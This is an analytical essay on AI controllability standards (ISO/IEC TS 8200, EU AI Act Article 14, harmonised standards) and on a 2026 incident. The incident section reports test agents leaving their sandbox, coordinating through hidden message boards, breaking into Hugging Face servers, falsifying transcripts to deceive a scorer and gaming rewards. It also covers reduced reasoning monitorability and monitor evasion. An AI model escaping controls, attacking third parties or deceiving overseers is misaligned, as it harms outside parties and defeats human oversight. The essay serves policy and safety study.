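ISO/IEC had good reasons to write a specification that doesn't depend on a system's objectives. The most practical one is that an auditor can test operational control. She can send the refund agent a few hundred pause commands under realistic conditions, measure the delay and estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, as in the sampling test for refund promises. No comparable procedure exists for certifying that a robot is suitably unsure about what its owner wants. Researchers are developing tests of disposition. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, is about turning any trajectory (a record of an agent's steps) into a shutdown evaluation. But such tests still measure behaviour, so an auditor would have to infer the objective behind it.

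A control requirement that does not refer to goals can also apply to any technique, including a rule-based credit program, a neural network that nobody can explain, and a purchased model whose training is a trade secret. A rule about acquired objectives might not clearly apply to the credit program and would be impossible to check for the purchased model. A rule about goals also has to specify whose goals count. National bodies from countries with very different political systems vote on ISO/IEC documents, and they can probably agree more easily on how a switch should work than on what an AI system should value.

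Limits can protect people even when the developers are wrong about what a system is trying to do. If a bank requires a supervisor's code for any refund above €100, the limit applies whether the agent is honest, confused or trying to maximise the number of happy customers. *The Oversight Game* supports treating control separately from goals. Its model addresses when to apply human oversight if people have limited time for it, without inferring what the human wants, and the paper presents this as a complement to research on preferences.

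Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, explain that such control needs either someone to define in advance what a system may do or a person to judge it in real time. Advance limits work well for engine fuel injection, which runs too fast for human supervision but which engineers can describe completely. If the context changes or the system's range of action has no bounds, developers can't design controls that limit failures. An agent that only pays refunds is closer to the fuel injector, while one with access to a company's whole computer network is closer to the unbounded case.

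The defence therefore works best for narrow systems that can't influence their own controls. It weakens as a system gains the ability to change its own permissions, persuade its supervisor or choose where it can be reached. The system's objectives then affect whether the switch works, so testing the switch alone gives incomplete evidence.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to describe a kind of control that covers more than the ability to switch a system off. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical account in 2018. They set two conditions. A system meets the *tracking* condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. It meets the *tracing* condition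 if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their moral responsibility for it.

The robot that leaves parcels at the gate fails the tracking condition, even if it has a stop button. The company sends it so that customers receive their parcels, but its behaviour doesn't vary with whether they do. A robot without a stop button could meet the condition if it reliably responded to the right reasons. Meaningful human control is therefore neither a stronger nor a weaker version of controllability in TS 8200, and a rule meant to ensure both would have to require each separately.

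The tracing condition also requires more of people than the specification's definition of a controller, under which a person must be authorised but need not be well informed. If Ben takes over the robot's controls without knowing that its training rewards an empty compartment, he is its controller, but it may not be fair to trace the robot's mistakes to him. The specification also allows a machine to be the controller, whereas tracing must end with a human.

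The account's main weakness is that it is hard to test. An inspector can't easily measure whether a system responds to "relevant moral reasons", and people disagree about which reasons are relevant. US weapons policy offers a more practical rule. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, under the Defense Department's 2012 directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement consistently with the operator's intentions should seek further human input or end the engagement. The rule refers to what people intend but results in an action that an inspector can check. A similar rule would require the delivery robot to call an operator if it cannot confirm that the parcel is at the door. The robot would still have to recognise when it was departing from what people intended, and a faulty objective does the most harm at this step.

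### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood argue that regulators and researchers often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and that this could produce requirements nobody can check. They define control as operational action taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures, such as a supervisor blocking a refund. Oversight either takes place afterwards, as when a manager reviews last month's refunds, or belongs to policy and governance. It aims to detect failures, repair the damage or create incentives to avoid future failures.

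This scheme counts some work on a system's goals as control. Manheim and Homewood classify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its training, as control before deployment. They classify a user's later fine-tuning to reverse the model's safety training as a failure or circumvention of control, rather than a lack of control from the start. Their usage supports the broad reading of TS 8200, in which retraining is a corrective action and the people who run the training are controllers. It doesn't show that ratings give a model the intended objective, since raters can only respond to the answers they see.

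The scheme also depends on where someone draws the system's boundary. On an automated production line with a human quality inspector, the inspector can be part of the system, as a human in the loop, or can oversee it from outside. Manheim and Homewood treat this choice as a management decision that companies should document. TS 8200 sets the boundary itself by combining the AI part and the controlling part into one system of systems. An assessor who tests only the AI part may therefore reach a different verdict from one who tests the whole product.

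Both texts treat control as necessary for oversight meant to prevent harm. ISO/IEC calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight" in clause 5.1, and Manheim and Homewood argue that someone who detects a problem in time can prevent harm only by using a control. They add that the overseer must understand the system well enough to detect failures, including its inputs, its components and how it responds to change. They also warn that a company can put a person in the loop only to meet a formal requirement, in a system that was never designed to act on that person's judgment. The refund shop's supervisor therefore needs training and time to review claims, as well as a pause button.

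## 2024 to 2026: human oversight in the EU AI Act and its standards

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, less than four months after ISO and IEC published TS 8200. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. If ISO/IEC is right that controllability is "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", complying with the Act requires at least part of what the specification describes.

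The claim is convincing for oversight that changes what a system is doing, but less convincing for review after the event. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and an auditor rereads last month's refusals and reopens those that look wrong. She needs records and the authority to reopen cases, but not a control point in the AI system. ISO/IEC also gives a narrow reason for the claim: controllability makes the human-machine interface technically feasible. Such an interface allows an overseer to act, but the overseer may still make poor decisions.

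The bank is a better example here than the refund agent, which probably isn't a high-risk system. Annex III of the Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

EU law required human control of some automated decisions before the AI Act, for instance in data protection. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, point out that those rules defined neither the extent of the control nor the tools for it, and left both to companies or the courts. Article 14 of the Act goes further by requiring providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental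 rights. Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What the public clauses of TS 8200 offer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | Observable states, and a definition of control that compares actual with expected output | Partial |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Nothing | Omitted |
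| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Nothing beyond making states observable | Omitted |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Instructions that change the system's state, and a warning that some effects are irreversible | Partial |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Control points, target states and a definition of a safe state | Supplied, though not as requirements |

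The last row is only a partial match. In the specification's own credit example, wrongly refusing a loan does not put the system in an unsafe state. A bank could therefore halt its system in a state that is safe by that example, even if the system had unfairly refused many applicants. Article 14 also protects fundamental rights, so a standard that used the definition would have to count unfair refusals among the "unwanted consequences".

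Ability (d) concerns the system's output rather than its states, which are the subject of TS 8200. A loan officer can disregard a low score by approving the application anyway, without changing the AI system's state. To do so, she needs software that accepts a decision contrary to the score and an employer who won't penalise her for it. Reversing an output is harder, because even if the bank withdraws a refusal a month later, the applicant may already have lost the house.

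The same distinction explains the gap at (c). A screen can display the state "assessment complete" next to the figure 0.62 without showing the officer whether 0.62 is a probability of repayment or the applicant's rank among others. Under TS 8200, the state would be observable in either case.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, deployers' other tasks include ensuring that input data is relevant and representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. TS 8200 requires only that a controller be authorised. It mentions "qualified stakeholders" who can observe a state but does not define what qualifies them. It also allows the controller to be a machine, whereas Article 14 assigns oversight to natural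 persons.

None of the five abilities involves setting or correcting a system's objective. Annex IV of the Act comes closer by requiring the provider's technical documentation to describe what the system is designed to optimise for. For example, the bank's supplier might have to record that it trained the model to predict repayment within twelve months. The loan officer still gets no power to change this written objective, and the documentation may not reveal what the model learned to look for.

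### How a standard gains legal effect

The Act leaves it to harmonised standards to specify details that Article 14 omits, such as how large a stop button should be and how fast it must work. These standards gain legal effect under Article 40 in several steps.

The Commission first asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard. Its request of May 2023 listed human oversight as item 5, according to Ho-Dac and Martinez. The bodies' joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, now works to a later request, C(2025) 3871. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* identifies this later request as the basis for the harmonised standards. National members comment on a draft in a public enquiry and vote on the text.

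After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission must still verify that it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, as the European Ombudsman has reminded the Commission. Only then can the Commission cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, a provider that follows it benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The bank's supplier could comply in another way, but it would have to demonstrate that its method meets Article 14.

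TS 8200 carries no such presumption of conformity. EU law defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request, whereas TS 8200 is an international specification that began as a proposal to SC 42. Sweden has adopted the text, but only as a national document. A supplier can use the specification as part of its evidence, but an authority doesn't have to presume that a system following it complies.

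Ho-Dac and Martinez ask how much of this work belongs to standards bodies. Legislators adopt laws democratically and anyone can read them for free, whereas private bodies adopt standards by consensus and charge for them. The EU's Court of Justice reserves rules that involve political choices for the legislature, and legal scholars usually count rules on fundamental rights among these. An engineering committee can reasonably decide how to measure the delay of a stop function, but whether an overseer may be a machine is closer to a political choice, and the legislature made it in the Act.

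The price of standards may also become a legal issue. In March 2024 the Court required a toy-safety standard to be published in full, which Ho-Dac and Martinez describe as a first. If compliance with the AI Act came to depend on particular clauses of TS 8200, people affected by AI systems could use that ruling to argue for free access to those clauses.

### How the specification's content could enter a harmonised standard

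JTC 21 could adopt an international text as a European standard. Its remit includes considering standards from SC 42, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. It has already begun this process with a draft on the logging of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI system logging* (2025) records that the ISO/IEC draft went to European enquiry in November 2025 as prEN ISO/IEC 24970, and lists the AI Act as the related law.

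The obstacle for TS 8200 is its form, because JTC 21 would have to turn a technical specification into a full European standard and most of its recommendations into requirements that an assessor could check. The Luxembourg data sheet names 17 of the 35 projects that JTC 21 had under way in July 2026, and TS 8200 isn't one of the 17.

A harmonised standard could instead cite TS 8200 as a normative reference and make its recommendations binding on anyone who claims conformity. According to CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU*, normative references in the European editions of IEC standards must be dated, active and published, and further rules apply to harmonised standards. TS 8200:2024 could meet those three conditions. However, the Commission has to verify a particular text, and TS 8200 cites ISO/IEC 23053 without a date, so part of the specification can change without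 a revision.

The easiest route is to reuse the ideas in TS 8200 without mentioning it. A drafter can base a new requirement on the distinction between a transfer of control and its use, or on the recommendation that states last long enough for people to act on them. Nothing formally prevents this, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the specification had any influence.

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has assessed international documents for this purpose. In 2023 it published a survey of AI standards, which Ho-Dac and Martinez call very complete and detailed, and an analysis of the preliminary European work plan. *EU Advances Harmonized Standards for AI Act Implementation* (Werner, 2024), published by the auditing firm BABL AI, describes later briefs by the JRC and the Commission's AI Office. It lists "verifiable human oversight" among the features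 that standards should have. This account is second-hand, and "verifiable" could be a strict or a loose requirement. Even a loose one would be hard to meet with the introduction of TS 8200, which states only that the effectiveness of control "can be tested". The clauses on verification and validation may come closer to meeting it.

### The European draft on human oversight

The first version of the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), the project record of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). JTC 21 later divided it, and in March 2026 ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) recorded a new Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight". By July, transparency had moved to Part 2 and Part 3 covered only human oversight. The current prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers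 only logging, so references to it as the human oversight standard are out of date.

Germany published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and held its public enquiry until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) follows Article 14 closely. It has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for a transition to a safe state. It also covers the main gaps in TS 8200:

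- Automation bias has two headings, one on awareness and one on testing.
- Interpretation has a heading on support for understanding outputs and another on training material.
- Time has a heading called "Reaction timeframe", and a further one for cases in which a person cannot technically intervene in real time.
- Workload appears under "Overload and conflict".

The free preview does not include the references, so it doesn't show whether the draft cites TS 8200. "Safe state transition" resembles the specification's wording, but the drafters could have taken "safe state" from Article 14.

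The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the bank, these could be the auditor's monthly check, a warning when refusals suddenly double, and an officer who watches each decision. TS 8200 is most useful for the last two, because both lead to action on a running system. The monthly check depends more on records, which Part 1 covers.

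The text could still change considerably. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the enquiry on prEN 18286, the draft on quality management for the AI Act, closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments. The draft won neither enough national members nor enough of the population-weighted vote. Portail Qualité listed it as published by July, so failing an enquiry need not end a project or even delay it for long.

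JTC 21 has more time than the Act originally gave it. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU institutions agreed on in May 2026, postponed them. According to Dhiman, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as the bank's credit assessments, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. If Part 3 moved as quickly as the quality-management standard, CEN and CENELEC would publish it by spring 2027, leaving the Commission about eight months to check and cite it before the first deadline.

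### ISO/IEC 42105

SC 42 is preparing its own standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. The scope in ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) states that the document "extends ISO/IEC TS 8200". The same sentence was in the committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024), so SC 42 kept it through at least one round of comments.

TS 8200 and ISO/IEC 42105 come from the same working group and appear to cover different parts of the subject, with TS 8200 covering the technical means of control and ISO/IEC 42105 the people who use them. The scope of ISO/IEC 42105 defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". This definition makes the controller a person, which TS 8200 leaves open, and adds monitoring as a separate task.

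National bodies had twelve weeks from 24 November 2025 to vote on ISO/IEC 42105 as a draft International Standard, and it was still in development in July 2026. Unlike TS 8200, it will be an International Standard if it passes, which would make European adoption simpler. But its title and scope describe it as guidance, so JTC 21 would probably need firmer wording before a provider could use it to claim conformity with Article 14. JTC 21 also has its own draft on the subject. ISO/IEC 42105 may therefore matter more outside the EU, or as a way for TS 8200's terms to reach European drafters.

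### Whether the power to intervene makes oversight effective

The main objection to building oversight on controllability is that people often fail to use the controls they have, or use them wrongly. Ho-Dac and Martinez cite Ben Green's 2022 review of human oversight policies, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that a human overseer can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable.

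Experiments on automation bias support the first part of his argument. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. All were free to ignore the suggestions, which is the ability Article 14(4)(d) requires. The experiment involved one medical task, and the size of the effect in a bank could be quite different.

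Poor oversight could be worse than none. Suppose the bank's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A loan officer reviews them all, corrects 10 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly overturns 38 (4%) of the 950 correct decisions. The bank ends up with 78 wrong decisions instead of 50, although every override worked as designed. Ho-Dac and Martinez accept that human control can be counterproductive when the machine performs better than the human. They mention aviation, where safety was a reason to replace manual operations with automation.

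Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for assuming that oversight works, and criticise Ho-Dac and Martinez for repeating the assumption without evidence. The criticism of Ho-Dac and Martinez is somewhat harsh, since they acknowledge the research on human failure in the same introduction. The criticism of the Act is stronger. The Act does not fully define effective oversight, so standards bodies have to, which worries Manheim and Homewood. They still think a human in the loop can work if developers design the system around that person and can give a substantive argument that the arrangement is effective.

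This means that a test of the override button covers only part of Article 14, just as measuring when a driver's hands reach the wheel covers only part of a takeover. Controllability may still be a prerequisite, since a radiologist who could not reject a suggestion would do no better on the images where it was wrong.

The European draft suggests that standard-setters take the objection seriously. Besides the headings on automation bias and workload, DIN lists one on reviewing who has been assigned to oversight and one on limiting how much residual risk a provider can leave to the deployer's measures. Such limits could stop a supplier from selling an unreliable credit model and relying on the bank's staff to catch its mistakes. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the draft also covers the independence of the people who check each match. Article 14 generally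 requires at least two people to verify such a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Headings can't show whether the requirements are strict enough. A section on testing for automation bias could require only a questionnaire about whether staff know the term, which the inexperienced radiologists might have passed. A more demanding test would insert known errors among real recommendations and count how many errors the overseers catch and how many sound recommendations they overturn. If the bank inserted 60 wrong recommendations and its officers caught 12, the detection rate would be 20%. An assessor would need a minimum rate to compare this with, and someone would have to decide whether the minimum should be the same for loans and cancer diagnoses.

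## 2025 to 2026: what autonomous agents show about the specification's assumptions

A loan officer who overrides a credit score is one person correcting one system. TS 8200 describes control in much the same way, and its opening clauses rely on five assumptions, although they don't present them as such:

- Developers can identify the states that matter in advance, even if, as clause 5.3.1 concedes, they may never find all of them.
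- Qualified people can observe those states.
- An authorised controller holds the control points.
- The system receives the controller's instructions and carries them out.
- The boundary of the system stays where its developers drew it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published detailed accounts, which let readers check each of the specification's assumptions against a real case.

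### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to the public, and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because exploiting the flaw could not yield the string.

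About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI's own technical report, from the same month, states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

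The two reports give the following sequence.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on a shared software service during training, and reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
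| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | Responders replaced it, closed the gaps they had found and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | No response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
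| 19–21 July | Gained further access inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated a new alert, recognised the connection, stopped the tests and told the public |

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, then found one more version and stopped it on 29 July.

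Most of the attack was over by the time Hugging Face acted. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects an outside process killed them but could not establish the cause, so it isn't clear that anyone decided to end the main part of the attack.

### A state that people saw and did not act on

An ExploitGym run has some obvious states, such as working, submitted and out of time. Working on an impossible task should also count as a state, because it changed what agents did. No model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

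TS 8200 allows for states that nobody has thought of, but here people had seen the agents communicating and did not treat it as a state that called for a response. An internal team observed it in May. In June, responders traced an alert to agents using the software service as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the communication even when they repaired the service in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

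OpenAI is now drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round a boundary. This names the missing states and attaches an instruction to each, as clause 5 would recommend. The list protects better against a repeat of the July events than against behaviour nobody has foreseen.

### Logs that nobody read in time

OpenAI's agents were observable, as clause 5.2 recommends, because the company kept transcripts that qualified people could read. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Many agents were frank in this text, including one that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

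Reading the transcripts was much harder than storing them. METR reviewed about 1,300, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to delegate most of the work to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits. It warns that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The reviewing agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

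OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of chains of thought and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. In July, 11.5 hours passed between the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face's servers and the first command that an agent ran on them, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent the worst of the attack. The message board would have left less time to respond, since it had 53 agents and 1,188 messages within three hours. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

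An observer must also be able to trust the record. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different runs, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own. The specification's four recommendations for states do not include preventing the system from altering the record.

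### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Monitoring a chain of thought helps only if the text reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, with lower results than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. This means that Astra's chain of thought contains less information that would give away misbehaviour, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

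OpenAI measured this under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which it tried to get the model to evade the monitors. In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text.

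According to the same overview, Astra breaks security and safety rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

A model can therefore behave better while being harder to observe. Under the specification's two conditions, Astra may be better at carrying out instructions but worse at representing its states to a controller. The 0% result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed that test around a failure it already knew about, and readable reasoning is most valuable for noticing failures that nobody has designed a test for.

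TS 8200 gives little guidance on how readable an AI system needs to be. Its recommendation covers states such as "waiting" and "paying", which a refund agent could display even if nobody could follow its reasoning. Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its computation without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking its design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would have to cover reasoning as well as states.

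### Who was in control

Many agents on the message board worked on assignments from other agents. One coordinator issued hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 transcripts METR sampled at random belonged to agents that had received work originating with it. The agents adopted commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared tools. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an instruction.

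Under the definitions in TS 8200, none of this was a transfer of control. Nobody had authorised the coordinators, so they did not count as controllers, just as the thief who hijacks the delivery robot does not. The definition is reasonable, but a log of authorised transfers would have stayed empty while hundreds of agents followed another agent's orders. To detect this, a developer would have to record whose instructions each agent acts on, including instructions from other agents.

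The humans' authority was not entirely clear either. OpenAI plans to settle who may pause activity, isolate a system or approve a restart after such an incident. Hugging Face had even less information and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI named its models only five days after the disclosure.

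### Instructions and boundaries

The written task limited agents to the intended flaw and included a warning that any other method would fail. Agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get round it. But when Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, the agents lost their access regardless of their goals, and one posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. The refund shop's supervisor has the same choice between typing "please pause" and revoking the agent's access at the bank.

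Successfully stopping one agent may not end its work, because other agents can continue it. The agent that started the main message board passed a file of its findings to another agent with more computing budget left, so the work would have continued even if someone had stopped the first agent. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

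TS 8200 treats controllability as a property of a system with its own states and control points. In July, the relevant system grew from a single agent in a sandbox to 1,200 agents, a shared software service, a third party's rented computer and finally another company's servers. An assessor who tested each agent separately might have found every one easy to stop and still missed that the group could continue after one was stopped. Clause 6.11 is titled "Collaborative control", which could refer to several controllers sharing one system or to several systems working together.

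OpenAI is developing tools that can halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. These tools would be control points in the specification's sense only if the company treated its whole testing platform as the system. That is probably the right choice whenever agents share services, because agents can reach one another through those services.

### Loss of control in systems safety

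Engineers in safety-critical industries already have a method that starts with the whole system of people and machines. In Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), accidents happen when a controller fails to keep a system within its safety constraints. In the associated hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers first identify the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then map the commands and feedback within the system, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one.

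*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI. The paper predates the Hugging Face incident, but three of the four types of unsafe control action it describes fit the incident well.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Missing when necessary | Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June |
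| At the wrong time | OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, a week after the break-in |
| For the wrong duration | OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, when agents could still find a way out |
| Given when unnecessary | None apparent |

STPA also examines the controller's *process model*, or its beliefs about the system. TS 8200 requires a system to represent its states, but a controller can see the correct state and still misunderstand it, as OpenAI's responders apparently did in June. Barrett and colleagues list mistaken beliefs that are particularly likely with AI. A controller may underestimate what the system can do, or believe that it pursues one goal when training has given it another. In one of their scenarios, an AI complies with commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals.

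The method lets a developer include goals in an analysis of operations without having to read the system's objective from a neural network. She can ask what would happen if her belief about that objective were wrong, and which of her controls would still work. For OpenAI's agents, revoking credentials would still have worked, but the written rule about the intended flaw would not.

The paper also reports Leveson's observation that controls often degrade for some time before an accident, as people become complacent or their understanding goes out of date. She advises against fixing only the final trigger. The events from May onwards match this pattern. The repair of 5 and 6 July is close to what she warns against, because it closed particular gaps while the message board's significance went unrecognised.

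Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not try to address alignment. They also leave out interactions among several AI agents, which were central in July. Their only worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats. They don't claim that the method finds every hazard.

### Weak controls or wrong goals

An engineer could explain the break-in without mentioning goals. Many workloads shared one credential, a supporting service had undiscovered flaws, staff misjudged the alerts, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that it uses in its products. OpenAI later found in tests that the standing instructions and software surrounding the model in its public products could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. On this account, the remedies are better monitoring and tested control points, which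 are the subject of TS 8200.

A hundredfold reduction might not be enough with so many agents. Reducing the 700 that attacked Hugging Face by that factor would leave seven, and it took only one agent to start the main message board. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's test didn't measure how many agents join an attack.

The repair in early July is better evidence that the agents' goals mattered. The measures OpenAI lists for those two days all concern the software service, and none changed those goals. By 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet. If a system keeps searching for gaps, each control point can be trusted only as far as its most recent test. Stronger controls could well have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but the agents would still have looked for a way in.

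Training had rewarded this kind of search. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but gained access to it, copied it and received a reward. In one training run behind the research model, OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. An operator can stop one agent, but the tendency remains until someone changes the training. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and plans to tighten security and change training.

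Agents can do damage without having hostile goals. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that a few hesitated on ethical grounds. One refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board both before and during the attack joined it.

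It is still unclear what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participating agents, though it did not check the results closely. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to examine how they had obtained the hidden string, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. Investigators with access to the agents' reasoning disagree about their aims, so an assessor who sees only a finished product has little chance of certifying its objective.

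The evidence that training caused the behaviour comes from OpenAI, because its agreement with METR excluded that question. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations to trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the cause.

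## 2025 to 2026: loss-of-control rules and what an alignment-related requirement would need

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States had written rules about loss of control before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The rules require developers to assess and manage this risk but let them choose most of the methods. A technical standard could supply those methods, and TS 8200 is an obvious candidate because it is about control.

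### The EU code of practice

The European rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models are among the most capable and pose what it calls systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the chapter over nine months. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected the extra duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

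Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it meets the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so it gives less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity.

According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Commission defines loss of control as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

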